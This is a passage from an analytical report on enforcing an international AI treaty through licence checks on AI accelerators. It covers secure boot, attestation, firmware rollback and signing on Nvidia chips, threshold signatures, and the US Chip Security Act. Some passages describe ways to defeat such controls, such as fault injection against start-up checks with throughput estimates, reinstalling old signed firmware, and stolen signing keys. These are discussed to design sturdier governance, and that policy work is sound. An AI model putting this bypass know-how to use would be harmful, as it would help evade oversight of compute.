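An accelerator designer cannot wait until then to change the algorithm. Petrie and Aarne's estimates of how long new security hardware takes to build and how long chips stay useful imply that the algorithm has to last about four to eight years from the start of design work. O'Gara and colleagues are less worried about attacks in general, because if accelerators last about three years, each new generation can fix the weaknesses of the previous one. That is less reassuring under a treaty, because a state that left could keep using its old chips.

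The safer choice is to put several algorithms on each chip, as Petrie recommends, including some that resist quantum computers, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. In 2025 Petrie described the quantum-resistant algorithms as still under review, but the US standards agency had published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. One of them, SLH-DSA, depends only on the strength of a hash function, so advances in other areas of mathematics should not weaken it. The new signatures are much longer, though. An elliptic-curve signature usually takes 64 bytes, while the shortest under the ML-DSA standard takes 2,420. If each of 10,000 blocks needed its own signature, every round of licences would grow from 640 kilobytes to 24 megabytes per chip. A network cable could easily carry that, but it would burden an authoriser that had to license a million chips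 every day.

Designers could instead make the checking circuit updatable. The chip would then need to recognise genuine updates, normally by verifying another signature. If that signature used the broken algorithm, an attacker could sign an update that removed the check.

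## Checks that current chips already contain

Adding security blocks to an accelerator's silicon would take years, but chips already on sale check signatures every time they start. Manufacturers built in these checks to keep out tampered firmware and to protect customers' data on rented machines. New firmware could use the same checks to make an accelerator depend on an external module, without any change to the silicon.

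### How an H100 starts

Nvidia publishes little about how its chips protect themselves. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the start-up of an H100 from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver code and the messages that pass between driver and chip. Three of the small control processors on the die do the work:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Code built permanently into the die checks the signature on this processor's firmware before it runs.
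2. The driver on the host supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which sets up and manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on the first part of that firmware, and the first part then checks the remainder.
3. The GPU System Processor appears to start the Secure Processor, which handles encrypted data and probably also signs reports about the chip's state.

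This sequence is the H100's secure boot, in which each piece of code checks the next one before handing over.

Some boards carry a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that also checks the first firmware file. According to the product brief for one version of the H100, quoted in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, this chip provides secure boot, key revocation and rollback protection. Rollback protection means storing a minimum version number and refusing any firmware below it. Petrie concludes from the brief that the H100 has the security features that firmware licensing needs.

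That conclusion is safer for secure boot than for rollback protection. The CEC1736 is an external module, and an owner could leave it off a new board. The die would still refuse unsigned firmware, because its own boot code repeats the signature check. But if only the CEC1736 stores the minimum version number, a new board would let the owner go back to old firmware. Treaty parties would need Nvidia to show that the die enforces the minimum too.

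Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives some evidence that Nvidia restricts firmware downgrades in practice. For confidential computing on Hopper, the H100's generation, Nvidia describes rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the rollback or only that Nvidia will not help if it fails.

### Proving what runs is different from controlling it

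The same processors let a chip prove what firmware it is running, a process called attestation. At start-up, the chip mixes a secret that Nvidia burned into its fuses with hashes of its firmware to derive a key pair, then signs a report with the private key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a firmware file or a configuration. A verifier follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia server whether they are still valid, and compares the records with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware.

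Attestation does not stop a chip from doing anything. A GPU that fails attestation can still train a model, although a careful customer will not send it confidential data. A TPM has the same limit.

Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, has a feature that looks more like a gate. The GPU releases the keys for confidential computing only after the attestation chain checks out, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But confidential computing is optional, and the owner can switch it off and reset the GPU, after which the keys no longer matter. A cloud customer would object because the mode protects its data from the GPU's owner, but a state training a model in its own data centre doesn't need that protection.

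Petrie and Aarne reach the same conclusion about software that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing to keep a signed record of training. The signatures make the record hard to fake, but an AI developer can always run other software that keeps no record.

| Feature | What it prevents | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Running firmware that the manufacturer has not signed | Run any signed firmware without asking anyone |
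| Rollback protection | Returning to firmware below the stored version | Keep the current firmware forever |
| Attestation | Lying about which firmware is running | Run anything and report nothing |
| Firmware that demands fresh licences | Working for long without permission | Attack the firmware or the start-up check |

Attestation can still support a gate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could issue new licences only after auditors had received evidence from attestation that the earlier work followed the rules. If the evidence did not arrive, the licence check would stop the chip.

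### Chips on sale in 2026

Nvidia has extended these features with each generation. TechInformed reports that Blackwell has stronger attestation and security controls than the two generations before it, Hopper and Ampere. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among all 72 of its GPUs and 36 host processors, according to VentureBeat. Attestation also has to include more hardware, and an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered how to verify dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

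Older designs remain on sale, however. The US government still allows some exports to China of the H200, a Hopper chip. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service monitors Hopper chips but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips can produce attestation reports, as Gu and colleagues show, so other verifiers could use those reports. Even so, the accelerators China can legally buy from NVIDIA are a generation or more behind in the features a treaty would rely on.

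An AI accelerator does not necessarily have fused keys or refuse old firmware. Each maker decides separately, so inspectors would have to check AMD's, Google's and Huawei's chips for both features before relying on a firmware gate.

### A licence check with no new circuit

Firmware can turn these features into a key check. The scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* uses licence files with rising numbers, and the chip records the highest number it has used. Petrie also describes a version for chips that cannot store that record safely. Like a security block, such a chip would send out a request containing random data and, once a regulator had signed the request, work for a set number of operations.

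This second version suits an external module, which could hold the private key and sign the requests as it would for a security block on the die.

The replacement argument fails here because it assumes that an attacker can reproduce the module's signals without the module. Updatable firmware enters the chip as an input at start-up and becomes part of the stored state s, not the fixed rule F. The permanent boot code is part of F, and it limits which firmware can get into s. If every firmware file that the chip still accepts contains the licence check, the owner cannot bring the chip into a working state without that check. A(s) then contains only signatures on the latest request, and nobody can produce one without the private key. The owner can still study the interface, lift the package off its board undamaged and afford the work, as the argument assumes, but the chip will stop without a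 valid signature.

Whether an external module can gate an H100 depends on what "unmodified" means. With the silicon and firmware that Nvidia ships, the chip runs without requiring authorization, so a module cannot gate it. With the same silicon but new signed firmware, a module could. The check would still happen on the die, but in code running on an existing processor instead of in a new circuit.

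Current chips already contain most of what a licence check needs. The H100 checks signatures at start-up, and its GPU System Processor establishes a fresh secret with the host's driver whenever confidential computing is on. That exchange is meant to show the host that the GPU is genuine. To enforce a licence, the GPU must instead verify the identity of the party it is communicating with.

Petrie estimates, without knowing the details of the chips' design, that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar use of firmware against smuggling. A chip would shut down if someone moved it without authorisation, tampered with it or let its licence expire. The aim is to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to achieve perfect security.

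### What the firmware depends on

**The manufacturer's signature.** Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware signing key could release firmware without the licence check. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in 2022 published two of its code-signing certificates, and others used them to sign malware. Those certificates were for Windows software, so the theft does not show that the firmware keys are exposed, but it does show that attackers target the company's signing material.

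**Refusing older firmware.** The driver includes the GPU System Processor's firmware, so an ordinary driver update could add a licence check to millions of chips. But an owner could remove the check by reinstalling an older driver, because its firmware also has a genuine signature. The chip must therefore apply its minimum version number to this firmware as well as to the firmware stored on the board.

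For chips already in service, someone has to raise that number when installing the new firmware, and the owner has a strong incentive not to. Petrie suggests confirming the change through attestation, if manufacturers add the number to the attestation report. Regulators could also require the update by law, or make it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

Every later release has to keep the check intact too. Petrie compares the scheme with Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining and expects a licence check to be simpler, because the check does not have to recognise a type of work. But the mining limit also shows how a signed release can undo a restriction. Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 gaming card to mine Ethereum at about half speed, but within weeks of launch it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. If something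 similar happened to a licence check, any owner who had saved the faulty release could use it until the chip's minimum version number rose above that release's number.

**An essential function and a protected meter.** The GPU System Processor is a good place for the check because it manages the GPU's resources and could refuse to set up memory or accept work. The meter is weaker. An H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and power use, and firmware could compare these counts with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces expose them.

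In normal operation, the host's administrators can also directly read and change many of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. Confidential computing turns on a firewall to prevent this. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's main register space with the firewall on, and all but about 0.2 per cent returned zero. Of the rest, 1,042 returned values, and nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of them do. Licence firmware would have to keep the firewall on permanently, and auditors would need an explanation of the registers that remain readable.

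**A start-up check that withstands faults.** A single check at start-up protects the licence firmware, so one well-timed fault could let the chip run firmware that doesn't enforce the licence. If the fault made the chip accept an old version, the attacker would not have to write new firmware. Suppose a fault works once in 10,000 attempts, as in the Xbox attack, and each attempt takes ten seconds. Unlocking one chip would take about 28 hours on average, and 100 automated benches could unlock 10,000 chips in about four months. The attacker would have to repeat the fault whenever a chip restarted, which would be a nuisance in a large cluster. Petrie describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch, but proposes the thousands of security blocks because firmware may have single points of failure.

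### If the manufacturer refuses or nobody trusts it

If Nvidia declined to sign licence firmware, nobody else could make an H100 require a licence, because secure boot would reject their firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that other companies make some of the components around an accelerator and could update the firmware on those. The network card's maker, for example, could add a licence check to the card. But an owner could replace the card with one that lacks the check, just as they could replace any other external module.

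A harder problem is that a government could order its own manufacturer to help it avoid the licence check. Suppose the United States and China agreed that all their accelerators would run licence firmware. Nvidia, under American orders, could sign a second version without the check and send it only to American data centres. Secure boot would accept it. China could do the same with Huawei's chips. The firmware check would therefore restrict each country's chips from foreign manufacturers, but not those from manufacturers it can compel.

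Attestation would not expose the deception, because the verifier relies on the manufacturer's certificates. Nvidia could issue a genuine certificate for a device key kept in software, then use that key to sign any report it liked. Publishing the licence firmware's source code would let the other side check what that firmware does, but not whether Nvidia had also signed other firmware.

The chip would have to stop accepting its maker's new firmware once both sides had approved a version. Raising the minimum version number would not do this, since the manufacturer could give a new file the same number. Burning a hash of the approved file into the chip's fuses would work, but then nobody could fix a flaw in that file. Requiring signatures from both sides would allow fixes, but current chips would need that rule in their boot code, which nobody can update.

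The remaining protections, such as enclosures, seals and guarded sites, do not require trusting the chip's maker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors' physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, so physical access is useful even when the manufacturer cooperates. That access has the limits described earlier, and it ends if a state expels the inspectors.

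### Chips that the update cannot reach

Without secure boot, firmware cannot gate an accelerator for long. Secure boot without rollback protection is only slightly better, since the owner can reinstall an old, genuine firmware file.

Many chips that do have both features would never receive the update. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The owners of those chips would have no reason to install firmware that locks them.

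For declared chips, inspectors could supervise the installation, raise the minimum version number and check an attestation report on the spot. The choices for older models that cannot accept a lasting update are to enclose them, keep them at a guarded site or retire them.

### What manufacturers had shipped by December 2026

No accelerator maker is known to have released firmware that stops a chip from running without a licence. The closest product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that runs on the server. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, described an early version that used confidential computing and signal delays to estimate which country a chip was in. In a CNBC report reposted by Vietnam Star, Nvidia said that the software could not disable chips and that "There is no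 kill switch".

The service is now generally available. Nvidia says the program that customers install is read-only and its source code is open to inspection. It checks the integrity of supported GPUs daily or when the customer asks, and sends the evidence to Nvidia for a verdict. Nvidia announced the service as optional but now requires some cloud operators outside the United States to run it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks the location of its own accelerators in its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

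A server can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with its device key so that another computer cannot answer for it. Scher and Thiergart identify that key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

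CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges such checks the best way to verify location at scale, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. In the more than 10 million scenarios CSET simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the checks did. But CSET warns of serious shortcomings. A location check can show regulators that a chip has gone missing, but the chip will keep working wherever it is.

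In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who used to design chips, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to require location tracking and prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, includes the location tracking but not the startup restriction. Its text, as quoted by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, rules out any reading that would require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

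The bill also leaves the choice of technology open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit of the site. An exporter might therefore comply without changing any firmware. The Semiconductor Industry Association still called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

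*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The March version of this chip bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the mechanisms, so exporters might have until late 2027 to adopt them.

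## Dividing the work between chip and module

Whether the key check runs in new circuits or in firmware, it is a small part of what a treaty needs. Something also has to decide which chips get permission, keep records, and apply new rules as AI develops.

The chip must perform any function that an owner could otherwise fake to keep the chip running. The module can perform a function if removing or faking it leaves the chip without a valid signature. For example, an owner who discards the module's rule-checking software also loses the private key, and the chip stops when its allowance runs out. This works only if the same protected device holds both the software and the key. Otherwise, an owner could run other software with the genuine key and get signatures for any work.

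| Job | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a fresh nonce | Die | Without it, old licences would work again |
| Checking the signature against a public key | Die | An owner who controlled this could approve their own licences |
| Counting use | Die | Without a counter, one licence would last forever |
| Switching off essential logic | Die | Anywhere else, the owner could go round the switch |
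| Checking the rules | Module | Needs a general-purpose processor, and the rules will change |
| Logging | Module | Needs room for months of records |
| Keeping the date | Module | Needs a clock and a battery |
| Installing updates | Module | Needs rewritable code |
| Counting approvals from several parties | Module | The parties and their voting rules may change |

The check on the die proves that the module is present, but not that the data reaching the module reflects the chip's real work. That check is enough for a rule that only limits total use, because the counter on the die measures that use directly. If a rule depends on what the chip computes, the die also has to protect its data link to the module. When full encryption would take too much computation, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudo-random part of the traffic, which takes a small fraction as much.

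### A rule that needs the extra room

A cap on the computation used to train one model shows why rule checking belongs outside the die. Thousands of accelerators share a training run, and adding up their counts gives the wrong total. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, because it has counted its own operations twice.

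Petrie and Aarne would have each module keep a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. The module sends this list of counts before any data, and the receiving module keeps the higher of the two counts for each accelerator. A list covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data the accelerators exchange.

The owner could still save a partly trained model and feed it into a new run as ordinary data. To slow this, the module could hold back large amounts of unexplained data for a few months. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. None of this would fit in a block of 40,000 transistors.

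### Separate or integrated

Petrie and Aarne see advantages in both a separate guarantee processor and one built into the accelerator. A separate processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish it without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore audit it, and engineers can reuse it with several kinds of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a trustworthy open-source version would take 10 to 40 person-years.

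An integrated processor is harder to detach than an external module and leaves no unprotected chips to divert. Spreading its circuits throughout the accelerator would make it even harder to disable, but outsiders would then struggle to audit it, and engineers would have to adapt it to each new accelerator. The manufacturer would also have to provide substantial help, which could mean sharing proprietary designs.

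As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a self-contained block with an open design inside the accelerator. A key check can make that block much smaller by leaving the guarantee processor outside. The accelerator's designer adds a circuit that sends out a nonce and accepts a signature, and the processor that produces the signature can be any model the treaty parties approve.

This gives a separate module the main security advantages of an integrated one. Removing the separate module stops the chip, and a chip diverted before assembly is already locked. The module still cannot observe signals that never leave the die, so it has less evidence for judging compliance with complicated rules.

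### When one side makes the chip

If an American company makes the accelerators, China might worry that the United States has a hidden way to run its own chips without licences, or to stop China's. The United States would have the same worries about Chinese chips.

An open design lets both sides check the block's logic, and the block is small enough that they can prove mathematically that it does what the design specifies. But a published design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the National Security Agency weakened two US cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

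Anyone who knew a hidden relationship between two constants in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could predict its output. A similar flaw in the block's generator would let an owner predict nonces and stockpile signatures for them, so the module should limit how fast it signs even if the nonces are supposed to be random.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the finished chips match the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one device in 1,000, and detailed imaging of some or all of those. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 5,000 altered chips, the chance is above 99 per cent. But if inspectors image only a tenth of the sample, and only imaging reveals the change, the same chance of catching one requires 50,000 altered chips.

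Aarne and Petrie also propose sending chips to testing facilities and customers at random, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a particular buyer. Random assignment does not help if the manufacturer changes the mask, because then every chip has the alteration. A single image could expose such a change if the change is visible.

The public key is easier to check, because anyone can read it in an image of the chip and compare it with the published one without revealing a secret. However, an image cannot show who has the private key. If the manufacturer generated the key pair, it could have kept a copy of the private key, so the states would have to generate the pair together, in a way that never gives any of them the whole private key.

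These checks would still leave some doubts. A test can show that the chip stops without a licence, but it cannot rule out a secret input that starts it again. If that input were 128 bits long, nobody could find it by trying every possibility. Even if the block is sound, the rest of the chip might contain another route to the logic the block is supposed to control. To rule that out, inspectors would need the layout around every block, and Nvidia's newest accelerators have hundreds of billions of transistors. A change to the silicon's chemistry might not show up in an image.

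As with licence firmware, the check is therefore more convincing to the country whose company makes the chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the physical enclosures that protect the other's chips. They would not have each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the maker could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other side's chips. China would probably still need inspectors or monitoring equipment at American data centres.

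### Who signs the licences

The die can check a single signature even when several governments must approve. With a threshold signature, each government holds a share of one private key, and an agreed number of them can together produce one ordinary signature. Engineers know how to do this with elliptic-curve signatures but have less experience with quantum-resistant ones.

The table shows the effect of the threshold when five governments hold shares and one of them leaves the treaty.

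| Signatures needed | Other governments that must help the leaver keep its chips running | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

As a safeguard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to license a chip. The chip would then stop only if all of them refused to sign. But a major state that left the treaty could sign its own licences, so the system would restrain only companies and the countries that cannot sign. With just two blocs, requiring one signature would restrain neither, while requiring both would let each stop the other's chips.

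Other decisions can have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. An update could also change who approves later updates. The module can handle these rules in software, but the die cannot adapt to them.

The module could check the governments' approvals itself. Each approval would have an expiry date, and nothing would have to leave the data centre. Petrie and Aarne propose bringing licences in through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. However, someone who extracted the module's private key would no longer need the governments' approvals.

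To limit the risk from a stolen module key, the die could keep two allowances and require both. The module would refill one every minute. The other would last a month, and only a licence that the governments had jointly signed for the chip's latest nonce could refill it. A stolen module key would then be useful for a month at most. However, every chip would have to send a nonce out of the building each month. The same circuit could check the module's and the governments' signatures, but no published design is known to combine allowances in this way.

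If updates expire, as they would have to if states wanted everyone to follow the latest rules, a government could refuse to sign the next one until it got its way, and every chip would lock when the current version expired. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of governments extend the current version. But a government might then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Keeping each government's key in a device that numbers everything it signs could make conflicting approvals impossible, or at least visible.

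### How others could abuse the off-switch

Anyone who can withhold licences can demand something in return for them. In the most dangerous case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state bypasses the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to license anyone else's, so its rivals cannot use their chips while it can still use its own.

This may be a reason to prefer verification alone. Aarne and Petrie compare two rival blocs that can either keep an agreement or race for the lead in AI. They give keeping the agreement a value of 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement pays only if

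1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1

where p is the chance that the first to break it wins, provided there is no catastrophe. So p has to be above about 74 per cent. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps p close to 50 per cent. If the chips enforce the rules, the other side first has to find its own way round them, so a secret bypass could give the cheater a longer lead.

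Enforcement looks better if a short violation could do irreversible harm before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie (2025) did not find this particularly plausible if verification worked almost in real time.

States could also limit the effect of withholding a licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback that always permits small clusters, or work that the authorities have already approved. A simple approximation on the die would gate the links between accelerators and leave each chip able to work alone. Withholding licences would then disrupt large training runs but not every service that uses the chips. Aarne and Petrie think a full fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that engineers could not patch a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

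### Nvidia's objection

In the 2025 statement quoted earlier, Nvidia argued that hackers would exploit kill switches and backdoors, that one flaw could disable many systems, and that buyers would lose trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia does accept optional software that the customer controls.

Part of Nvidia's argument does not apply to a licence check. The chip has no shutdown command for a hacker to send, and a stolen signing key would let a thief run chips, not stop them. If the design is public, the control is not secret either. The worry about a single point of failure is justified, though. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would eventually stop every chip, and nobody can patch hardwired circuits. Nvidia also objects to any permanent control beyond the user's reach,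 so publishing the design would not satisfy it.

Nvidia notes that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, which would exempt much of this equipment but not a data-centre accelerator used by a hospital.

Nvidia's example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block this access and keep the encryption. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the access was in place, so a user could try up to 65,536 values until a false one passed.

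Clipper shows how a weak check lets users escape a control, which is why the block needs 128-bit nonces. It is weaker evidence that a licence check would expose customers' data, because the check doesn't read any. But a licence check, like Clipper, would require buyers to trust keys that governments hold, and distrust of that arrangement helped to end the Clipper programme.

### The Chip Security Act

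The Chip Security Act, the American location-tracking bill, has revived the same dispute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill against the comparison to Clipper. A software update could add the location check described earlier, which is accurate to about 50 miles, without reading the customer's data or affecting the chip's performance.

The advocacy group also argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause quoted earlier says only that the Act does not require them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes draft language that prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones throttling and other intrusive measures until after a feasibility study.

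The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would also let the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms later. According to Rehman, the department would have up to two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, those requirements might not apply until late 2030. They could include better tracking, but a licence check seems to be excluded because it can stop the chip from working.

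Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three chip bills for the first time, giving the last approval needed to add them to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Act had not become law by 5 December.

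China opposes the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists the Chinese government and Nvidia among the opponents of location verification. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill and called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's regulator had already demanded that Nvidia explain an alleged backdoor in the H20.

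These objections concern controls that the United States would put in chips sold abroad. They don't show how China would respond to a check that the two countries designed together and applied to both countries' chips.

Transformer also reports a concern that mandatory tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American technology. That would work against one of the bill's aims, since an earlier version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, calls for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide. If buyers moved to Chinese accelerators, a treaty would depend more on Chinese manufacturers adding the same check.

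### Chips already sold

A new chip design doesn't change the accelerators that customers already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators at the frontier. That includes 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, which is a rough guess, although some sources say a major change to an Nvidia design takes about three years. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years are the time older chips take to fall behind, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips.

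If manufacturers began work in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. A small key check might be quicker to design than a whole guarantee processor, but completing the change would still require a new chip generation and time for the old one to become outdated.

The number of chips without the check would keep growing during the design work. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every 10 months. If that continued, the total computing power of chips without the check would be about 2.3 times today's level after one year and 28 times after four.

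Once every new chip had the check, the older chips' share of the total would fall to about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years, assuming the same doubling time. If growth slowed to a doubling every 20 months, the shares at those times would be 33 and 20 per cent. Petrie and Aarne think growth may slow after 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

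Export controls make the gap longer for China. The defence bill may also include a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. China would then have more older accelerators, which would never contain the new circuit. Petrie and Aarne consider hardware that can be added later especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. They think a well-funded outside project could deploy it in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. Licence firmware could be deployed faster on chips that can accept it, but both routes can reach only chips inspectors know about.

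Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing accelerators, then recalling some of them for retrofitting. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of these chips. However, they doubt that anyone could prove that no government has a secret data centre.

Older chips also keep working after they fall behind the frontier. Aarne and Petrie argue that controlling the most advanced development will probably be enough, because whoever has the most computing power can also build better defences. But they acknowledge that better algorithms could eventually make dangerous models possible with less computation. A state that kept its old accelerators could then train one on chips that no module or licence could stop.
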